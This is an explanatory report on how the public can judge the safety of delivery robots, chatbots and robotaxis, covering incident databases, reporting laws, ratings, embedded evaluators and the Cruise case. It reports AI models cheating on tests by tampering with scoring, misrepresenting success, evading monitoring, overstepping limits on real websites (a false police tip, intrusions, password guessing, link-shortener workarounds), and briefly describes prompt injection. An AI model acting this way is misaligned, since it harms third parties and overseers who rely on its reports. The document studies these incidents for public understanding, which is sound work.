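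The companies' handful and the petition's 1,000 can both be accurate. The most common complaint in the petition is that a robot stopped in the middle of a pavement or crossing, which doesn't necessarily injure anyone. People who dislike the robots are also more likely to find the petition and fill out its form, and its total covers a different period from the companies' figure. Like witnesses' videos, the petition's reports can't show how often trips go wrong.

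### Two shattered bus shelters

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco robot smashed the glass of another. The crashes would have looked like the same fault to a witness, but the companies gave different explanations in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). Serve said that three sensors had failed to detect the glass at once, and it updated its software so that robots slow down near shelters. Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter, and it gave its operators more training.

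People watch Coco's robots remotely all the time, while Serve's mostly drive themselves. A pedestrian can't see whether a person or the robot is making the decisions, or whether a new rule for operators has worked.

Coco added that this was its first collision with "a structure like this" in more than a million miles. One such crash in a million miles is consistent with a true rate of up to about one per 211,000 miles. The claim covers only structures, so it leaves out people who trip over a robot. Most of those miles were also in other cities, where the robots may have passed fewer glass shelters. Nobody outside the company can check the mileage from the public record.

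The city made the companies pay for the repairs and let the pilot continue. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed to improve. Before the crashes, 83.7% of residents who answered a survey had strongly opposed letting the companies expand across the 1st Ward, and the ward's alderman had refused to allow it. The city had also added a category for robot complaints to its 311 service. The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

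At the end of August, a runner filmed a crowd of Coco robots blocking a pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots change route at once as they left their station, according to 6abc's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

### Disabled pedestrians

A robot parked on a kerb ramp may leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road, though most people can step around it. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) reports that the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship robots after a student who uses a wheelchair tweeted that one had partly blocked a ramp. A robot can block a ramp without hitting anyone, so an injury count would not have included this problem.

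Robertson says that the Chicago petition includes reports from people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, and that some of the reported incidents were collisions. Coco and Serve say that their robots slow down near pedestrians, and that their teams review all the evidence, including video, when somebody reports a safety issue. Those answers are relevant to collisions, but a pedestrian can't learn from them how often a robot stops where a wheelchair needs to pass.

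*Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots* (Wessling, 2021) reports that the city's accessibility advisory committee proposed the ban because robots could be hazards for people with low mobility or vision. A blind pedestrian can't use a robot's flag or lights to avoid it, and may not be able to read the company's name and number afterwards.

Someone who uses a ramp every day will soon notice if robots often block it, and her dated photographs may be better evidence than anything the company publishes.

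### How incidents become public

No federal list fills these gaps. When the Inquirer asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission who tracks robot incidents, the commission suggested NHTSA. NHTSA replied that a slow robot that mostly travels on pavements isn't a motor vehicle under the law, and referred the question back to state and local authorities.

The public therefore hears about incidents mainly when somebody films one or looks for records. Security footage and phone videos made the shelter crashes famous. At Arizona State University, a Starship robot abruptly changed direction and knocked over an employee, then reversed towards her while she was on the ground. This became public because 404 Media obtained the police report through a public records request and published *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*. According to the report,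 Starship's representative wanted to offer her the company's insurance details and "promo codes" for the delivery service.

Volunteer databases depend on the same sources. The AI Incident Database's *Coco Delivery Robot Reportedly Crashed into Chicago Bus Shelter* (2026) cites a single news article, and its editors created the entry more than three months after the crash. The entry puts the crash at about 4 p.m., while the article on the GRASP Lab's website puts it at about 8:30 a.m. The difference matters because the company blames the light. The database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot* lists only two incidents, the other shelter crash and a collision with a Waymo, and omits the man who needed stitches. A short list in such a database is therefore almost no evidence that a company's robots are safe.

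A delivery robot can also cause injuries to people it doesn't touch. On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a crossing on a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, injuring up to nine passengers, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals lined up. The company kept its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

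The bus company says the robot left before the police arrived, but Starship says its data show that the robot moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Starship holds the data, so a witness who wants her own evidence should immediately photograph the robot's name and number and where it is standing. She can then report the incident to the company and to the city or state, and ask the company to keep the video.

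## What public safety record do consumer chatbots have?

Consumer chatbots have no equivalent of NHTSA's public list of robotaxi crashes. A witness can photograph a delivery robot that has hit somebody, but when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, there is usually no witness because the conversation is private. The teenager may not realise that the advice is dangerous, and the company that holds the transcript may never look at it.

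A parent choosing a chatbot for a 13-year-old can look up what the developer has published, search incident databases and read outside ratings. Some laws require companies to report incidents, but so far the public has seen almost nothing from those reports.

### Developers' system cards

A system card is a report that a developer writes and publishes about a model's abilities, tests and known faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers safety tests before release, how the models respond to requests that break the company's rules, and whether they cheat on tasks. The developer also chooses what to test.

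The percentages in a system card can differ widely because they measure different things. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises part of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, and the model behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Anthropic also ran an automated monitor over the model's outputs and found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of them, or one in 500,000.

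The first figure comes from a situation the testers set up to go wrong. The second is closer to what a user wants to know because it is a share of outputs, though it counts only the dishonest outputs the monitor detected. At that rate, a person who read 20 outputs a day would see a dishonest one about every 68 years, while a service producing 100 million outputs a day would produce up to 200 dishonest ones daily. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

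A parent also can't judge the safety of the app their child uses from the card alone, because the card describes the underlying model. The app adds its own instructions, age settings and parental controls, which can make the model safer or riskier.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports for its chatbot entries, as it does for delivery robots. Its entries label the companies and systems as "alleged". Its editors may group a case that closely resembles an earlier one under the first entry, so the number of entries is not a count of incidents, even of those that reached the news.

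The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news stories and uses AI to summarise and classify them. In one entry, *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami*, nobody was hurt, but the monitor classified the event as an incident because property was damaged. A parent who only counted entries would weigh the loss of that robot the same as the death of a child.

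Serious harm involving chatbots often becomes public through lawsuits. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in their chatbots, and databases can record these cases from the news coverage. If a user follows bad advice about a drug, feels ill for a day and recovers, the incident will probably never appear in a database.

Other projects collect complaints directly from users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, gathered from public posts and classified by a language model. The site rates 79% of them as negligible or minor, and 121 as severe. It warns that these are "reports, not verified events". Many of the posts come from sites that programmers use, so readers can learn little from them about children's chatbots. The evaluation organisation METR keeps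 a smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

None of these collections can show how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody knows how many conversations they were drawn from. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* can give rates because it starts with 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. A similar study of teenagers would need a representative sample of their private conversations with chatbots.

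### What companies must report by law

The table shows the main reporting duties in California and the European Union as of December 2026.

| Law | What the company must report | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous, combined information once a year, first due on 1 January 2027 |
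| California's SB 243, with reports from July 2027 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services, and the company's procedures | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports, on the office's website |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
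| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | National authorities | No routine publication |

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also file reports. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

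Very few chatbot harms would meet the law's definition. It covers injury or death that results from someone stealing or altering a model, or from a developer losing control of one. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring are covered too. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous drug dose to one child, any resulting harm would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

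The public won't see the individual reports. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* says the first annual report to the state legislature is due on 1 January 2027. It will cover the incidents that the office has reviewed, and the office can choose whether to review incidents reported by the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says the office also receives confidential summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

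SB 53 is more useful to a parent for the reports that companies must publish themselves. Developers of the most powerful models must release a report on each new model at launch, so system cards are no longer entirely voluntary in California.

SB 243 addresses parents' worries more directly. It applies to companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs. Companies must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A parent can look for that procedure now. If it's missing, that is a reason for caution, though finding it doesn't show that the chatbot follows it.

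The referral figures will be hard to interpret because the required report doesn't include the number of users. A company that reports ten times as many referrals as another may have ten times as many users, attract more people in distress, or be better at noticing them. Even a well-run company may report many referrals. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people.

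The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than SB 53's. It includes a death or serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, so it could cover harm to a single chatbot user. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice agreed to send a first report of a death within ten days. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems has no practical effect until the postponed rules start, and even then it won't cover most consumer chatbots. A parent can't read either kind of report, and would probably hear of one only if a regulator took public action.

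### Outside ratings

Several outside organisations assess AI products or companies. The 2025 AI Agent Index is an academic survey of what developers disclose about their agents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews films and apps for families, also reviews chatbots. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the results of its own tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026.

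| Rating | Method | Results | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index, 2025 | Researchers gathered public information about 30 agents | 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information on outside testing | Paperwork |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D for Meta | Mostly paperwork and company policy |
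| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Testers chatted with the products, often through teenagers' accounts | ChatGPT moderate risk, Gemini's versions for children and teenagers high, Meta AI unacceptable | Behaviour in tests |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios to see how often they cheated | From 0.8% of runs to 62.8% | Behaviour in tests |

None of these ratings measures harm to users, but the Agent Index does show how little a bystander can look up. Internal safety results were publicly available for only five of its 30 agents.

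Common Sense Media's reviews are the most useful to parents because its reviewers test the product a child would use. They gave Gemini credit for telling children that it was a computer and not a friend, but found that it could still give them inappropriate material about sex and drugs, and unsafe mental health advice. Companies have since replaced the models in those reviews, so a review's date matters, as it does for crash-test ratings.

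Gray Swan has newer figures from a test in which cheating means getting credit for a task without doing it properly, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

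The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be. Each result is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, just outside that range, but its score is uncertain too, so this test is not a good basis for a buyer to choose between the two models.

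A parent would also learn more from some of the tracker's other tests. Gray Swan reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics, where lower scores are better. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this means a parent can't check whether the questions resemble anything a child would ask.

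### Do the ratings agree, and do they predict harm?

In 2025, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google and Meta, though Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was narrow in the institute's scores. Two random rankings of four companies would match one time in 24, so the agreement is mild evidence that both ratings reflect something real. However, the same news stories may have influenced both raters, and Common Sense Media rated Claude as a product for adults. In Gray Swan's cheating test a year later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places, ahead of all of Google's.

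The agreement is weaker for particular harms. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, working with a Stanford mental health laboratory, judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots handled explicit statements fairly well but missed warning signs spread over a long conversation. A parent who had read only that Claude was low-risk for adults would have had no reason to expect this.

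Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI that reads it. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. A company's overall grade can also hide large differences between its models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Measurements of the same behaviour can differ widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares estimates of cheating on cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of test logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found it in 37.1% of successes. These figures don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and ways of counting were different, but a reader's impression of how common cheating is would depend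 heavily on which figure they saw.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and spelled out the consequences, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although some of the instructions raised the rate for four models. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. So a low cheating rate in one test doesn't mean that a model rarely cheats elsewhere.

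Nobody appears to have shown that any of these ratings predicts harm in use. Researchers could check crash-test star ratings against records of real collisions. To do the same for chatbots, they would need each model's rate of harm per conversation, which no public source provides.

Faisal describes research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Cheating scores are therefore plausibly some evidence of a model's wider behaviour. But the research links one kind of misbehaviour to another, and a model that never cheats on office tasks could still give a depressed teenager bad advice.

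### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes how the company's own models misbehaved on real websites by running commands on somebody else's server, submitting a sensitive form, getting round restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on which pages they could open. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It didn't name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

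The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not filling out forms. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

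The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police say they knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police roughly nine days later. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

This incident shows how much a public record can miss, although it happened during a test and so isn't direct evidence of what Claude does in a consumer app. No journalist had noticed the tip, so no incident database could have listed it, and it was far too minor to fall under SB 53. The public knows about it only because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found.

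A company's search can also miss incidents. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

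Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, although the model's behaviour hadn't changed, because the larger scan included many transcripts from work in which such a break-in could hardly have happened. The smaller set is closer to the right measure of exposure because it consisted of security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet.

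### The penalty for candour

Anthropic's disclosure brought it bad publicity. On the same day, Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, told readers that the police had gone months without hearing about it. Google took a different approach to an incident in May, when its Gemini model guessed passwords and got into three real companies' websites during a security test. Bot Mutiny reports that Google didn't disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it. (Google says the model stopped each time.)

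Counts of published incidents, like counts of recalls, can make a safer company look more dangerous. Suppose one company has ten incidents a year, finds eight and publishes all eight, while another has 40, finds ten and publishes two. The first company has a quarter as many incidents but looks four times as dangerous because it publishes four times as many.

Something similar happens in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight nursing units and found more recorded medication errors in those with better leadership, probably because nurses there were more willing to report mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to treat a count of reported errors as a measure of danger.

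Readers can't always correct for this by assuming the worst about companies that publish nothing. If they could, companies with few incidents would publish to avoid suspicion, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. But Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that when a silent company may have nothing to disclose, readers can't assume the worst, and a company with bad news can hide among those with no news. A company can also avoid having AI incidents to disclose by not looking for them.

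The criticism of Anthropic was partly fair. The police objected to the delay, and a company that lets its model act on real websites should take less than 72 days to notice a false police report. Such criticism encourages companies to monitor their models better. But if people think less of a company just because it published an incident, other companies have a reason not to publish theirs. A law that made every company publish the same kinds of incident, along with the total number of conversations they were drawn from, would remove much of the advantage of staying quiet. California's reports will be anonymous and the EU's are confidential, so neither does this yet.

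## How can a layperson judge the people who do the checking?

Readers of a company's incident report have to decide whether the company found and published every incident. An outside checker doesn't remove this problem, because a parent who can't test a chatbot can't test the checker's work either. Most assurances reach the public second-hand, so a bystander usually has to judge the people who give them.

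In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two rival experts to believe without becoming an expert. He lists five possible sources of evidence.

| Source of evidence | Example for a robotaxi | What a layperson can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A company and a critic dispute a crash rate | See who answers objections, but seldom whether the answers are right |
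| Agreement among other experts | Several studies find fewer crashes | Count the studies, but not easily tell whether they are independent |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | An auditor's accreditation | Look it up |
| Interests and biases | The company paid for the study | Often find out, if the study discloses its funding |
| Track record | Earlier verdicts that events confirmed or refuted | Check it, where the outcome is visible |

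Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to judge because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. She may still notice that one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't, which Goldman treats as an indirect sign of expertise. For example, when TRUSTe complained that the outside ratings of its members were unfair, Edelman repeated the comparison in a later paper in a way that partly allowed for this. A reader who can't judge the statistics can see that Edelman answered the objection. Quick, polished answers deserve less weight, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

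Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may be due to companies funding research on their more promising drugs, in which case their favourable conclusions could be accurate. A reader usually can't tell whether they are, so she has reason to discount favourable conclusions in a company-funded report and take unfavourable ones seriously.

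Goldman thinks a track record may be the best source of evidence about an expert, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

Checking whether an evaluator's past verdicts turned out right reveals little when the harm is rare. Suppose an evaluator judges that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the next year. The verdict will look right 99.9% of the time if the true chance is 0.1%, but also 95% of the time if it is 5%. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. A bystander can learn more from how candid the evaluator has been about faults that came to light sooner.

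### Why agreement may count for little

If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Goldman shows this with the likelihood ratio. Let H be the claim that a car is safe, X the first checker's approval and Y the second's. The ratio for both approvals together is:

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

The first bracket is the ratio for the first checker alone. The second bracket is how much more likely the second checker is to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second checker always copies the first, both probabilities in that bracket are 1, and the second approval changes nothing. It also changes nothing if the second checker copies the first 80% of the time, as long as it does so equally often for safe and unsafe cars.

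Goldman accepts that a second checker adds something if it either gathers its own evidence or examines the first checker's reasons critically enough that it might have caught a mistake.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers choose their leader well. If a hundred engineers could have relied on any laboratory and all chose the same one, their choice is some evidence that the laboratory is good, even if none of them repeats its tests. Such agreement is probably weaker evidence about AI companies, because people who repeat a company's safety figures often had no other figures to choose from.

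### Five questions about a checker

A layperson can turn all this into questions that don't require her to understand the tests:

- Who pays the checker? Money is the obvious interest, but a checker may also depend on a company for access or for the next invitation.
- What access did it have? Somebody who has searched the raw records can find things that a reader of the company's summary can't.
- Who can edit or delay its report, and may the checker tell readers when that happens?
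- Has it ever published bad news about a company it depends on? If it would approve everybody, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.
- What does it lose by being wrong?

The answers to these questions are often in a report's notes on funding and method, which readers often skip. If an answer is missing, a reader can't rule out the worst possibility.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Outsiders are supposed to read that material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that Anthropic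 can't veto those reports. It can, however, require narrow redactions of sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR does well on who pays it and on whether it reports bad news. It takes no money for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. This review is more informative than a simple pass because it shows that METR will criticise an argument even when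 it accepts the conclusion.

The weak point is that the company being checked can edit the report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, starting on 12 August, and held about 15 interviews. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, a plausible reason that readers can't check.

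The public therefore got the experts' conclusion without most of the argument for it. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that right, readers would not have known how much they were taking on trust.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public report from August in which Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a criticism no outsider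 could have made from the public version alone.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors on 16 November. They publish independently, subject to redactions and delays, and their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

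Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee mentioned that a safety monitor had been switched off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what the employee had said.

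In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

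OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay protects the public if the finding is a security hole that attackers could use, but it mainly protects the company if the finding is that the company ignored a warning.

The four assessors also have different jobs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it reassures the public less than a report written for outsiders would.

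An evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because companies choose whether to give it access. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't final. A harsh first report could make that assessment harder to negotiate, and people might not find out for years if the report was too kind. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and that list will be worth reading even for someone who skips the technical findings.

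### An insurer's evidence

An insurer has a stronger reason to get the risk right, since it loses money if it underestimates crashes. In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, published a study of Waymo's liability claims. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Based on Swiss Re's data, human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Those are reductions of 88% and 92%, but the second figure is based on only two injury claims, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

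Swiss Re contributed data that Waymo didn't control, on more than 500,000 claims against human drivers. But Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and Waymo supplied its own mileage, so the study is only partly independent of Waymo's own safety figures. The same is true of the study by IIHS, which insurers fund, because it also used Waymo's mileage. If Waymo exaggerated its mileage, all three would understate its crash rate. Waymo would find it harder to leave out claims, because people who want money for a crash have their own reason to come forward.

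Some insurers say they still lack credible claims data on driverless cars. They and Swiss Re can both be right, because "credible" has a technical meaning in insurance. By one traditional rule, an insurer relies fully on a group's own record only after about 1,082 claims, enough for a 90% chance that the count is within 5% of its true average. With fewer claims, the insurer gives the record partial weight, calculated by dividing the number of claims by 1,082 and taking the square root. Waymo's nine property claims would get a weight of about 9%, and at the same claim rate Waymo would need roughly 3 billion miles to reach full weight. Nine claims against an expected 78 are strong evidence that the cars cause less damage than human drivers do, but poor evidence of exactly how much to charge for insuring them.

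An insurer also loses less money on a mistaken study than on a mispriced policy. The premium it charges after examining the claims would be a better signal, but the public rarely sees it. Even a low premium would reflect only behavior that leads to claims, not, for example, a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus without hitting anybody.

### What Cruise told regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

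Cruise met officials from several agencies the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a later investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's staff planned to rely on the full video to show what had happened, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing the video clearly. Cruise told journalists about the other driver's crash and the robotaxi's hard braking but not about the dragging, which its early written reports to NHTSA also left out.

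California's DMV said the video it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop. Cruise disputed this. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars weren't safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Most of the public first heard about the dragging that day, three weeks after the crash.

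| Who acted | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

The fines total about $2.1 million, roughly what Cruise lost every seven hours in 2023, when its losses for the year were about $2.7 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It halted its driverless cars across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

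Quinn Emanuel's report is a good test of the five questions, because Cruise hired the firm. The firm criticized Cruise for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive officials in the briefings. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in the criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The briefings and the false report were separate acts, so the admission doesn't strictly contradict the firm's finding. Still, anyone who had read only the report Cruise paid for would have had a milder view of the company.

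### Regulators who depend on the company

The regulators had the legal power to demand the footage, but first they had to know there was something to ask for. While they relied on Cruise's briefing, having several agencies involved offered little protection. If the DMV, NHTSA and the mayor's office had all said they saw no cause for alarm, their statements would have been close to a single opinion in Goldman's terms, because each agency would have been repeating Cruise's account.

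A conversation between two agencies ended the dependence, because one had understood something the other had missed and its account wasn't just a copy of the other's. Austin's school-bus cameras were a more reliable independent check, since they recorded Waymo's cars whether or not Waymo reported anything.

Regulators have to use company evidence because only the company has the car's logs. A bystander can't audit how they use it, but when an official says that a robotaxi or chatbot is safe, the bystander can look for the source of the claim. The claim deserves more weight if the official checked it against police records or the regulator's own tests, and much less if every fact in it came from the company.
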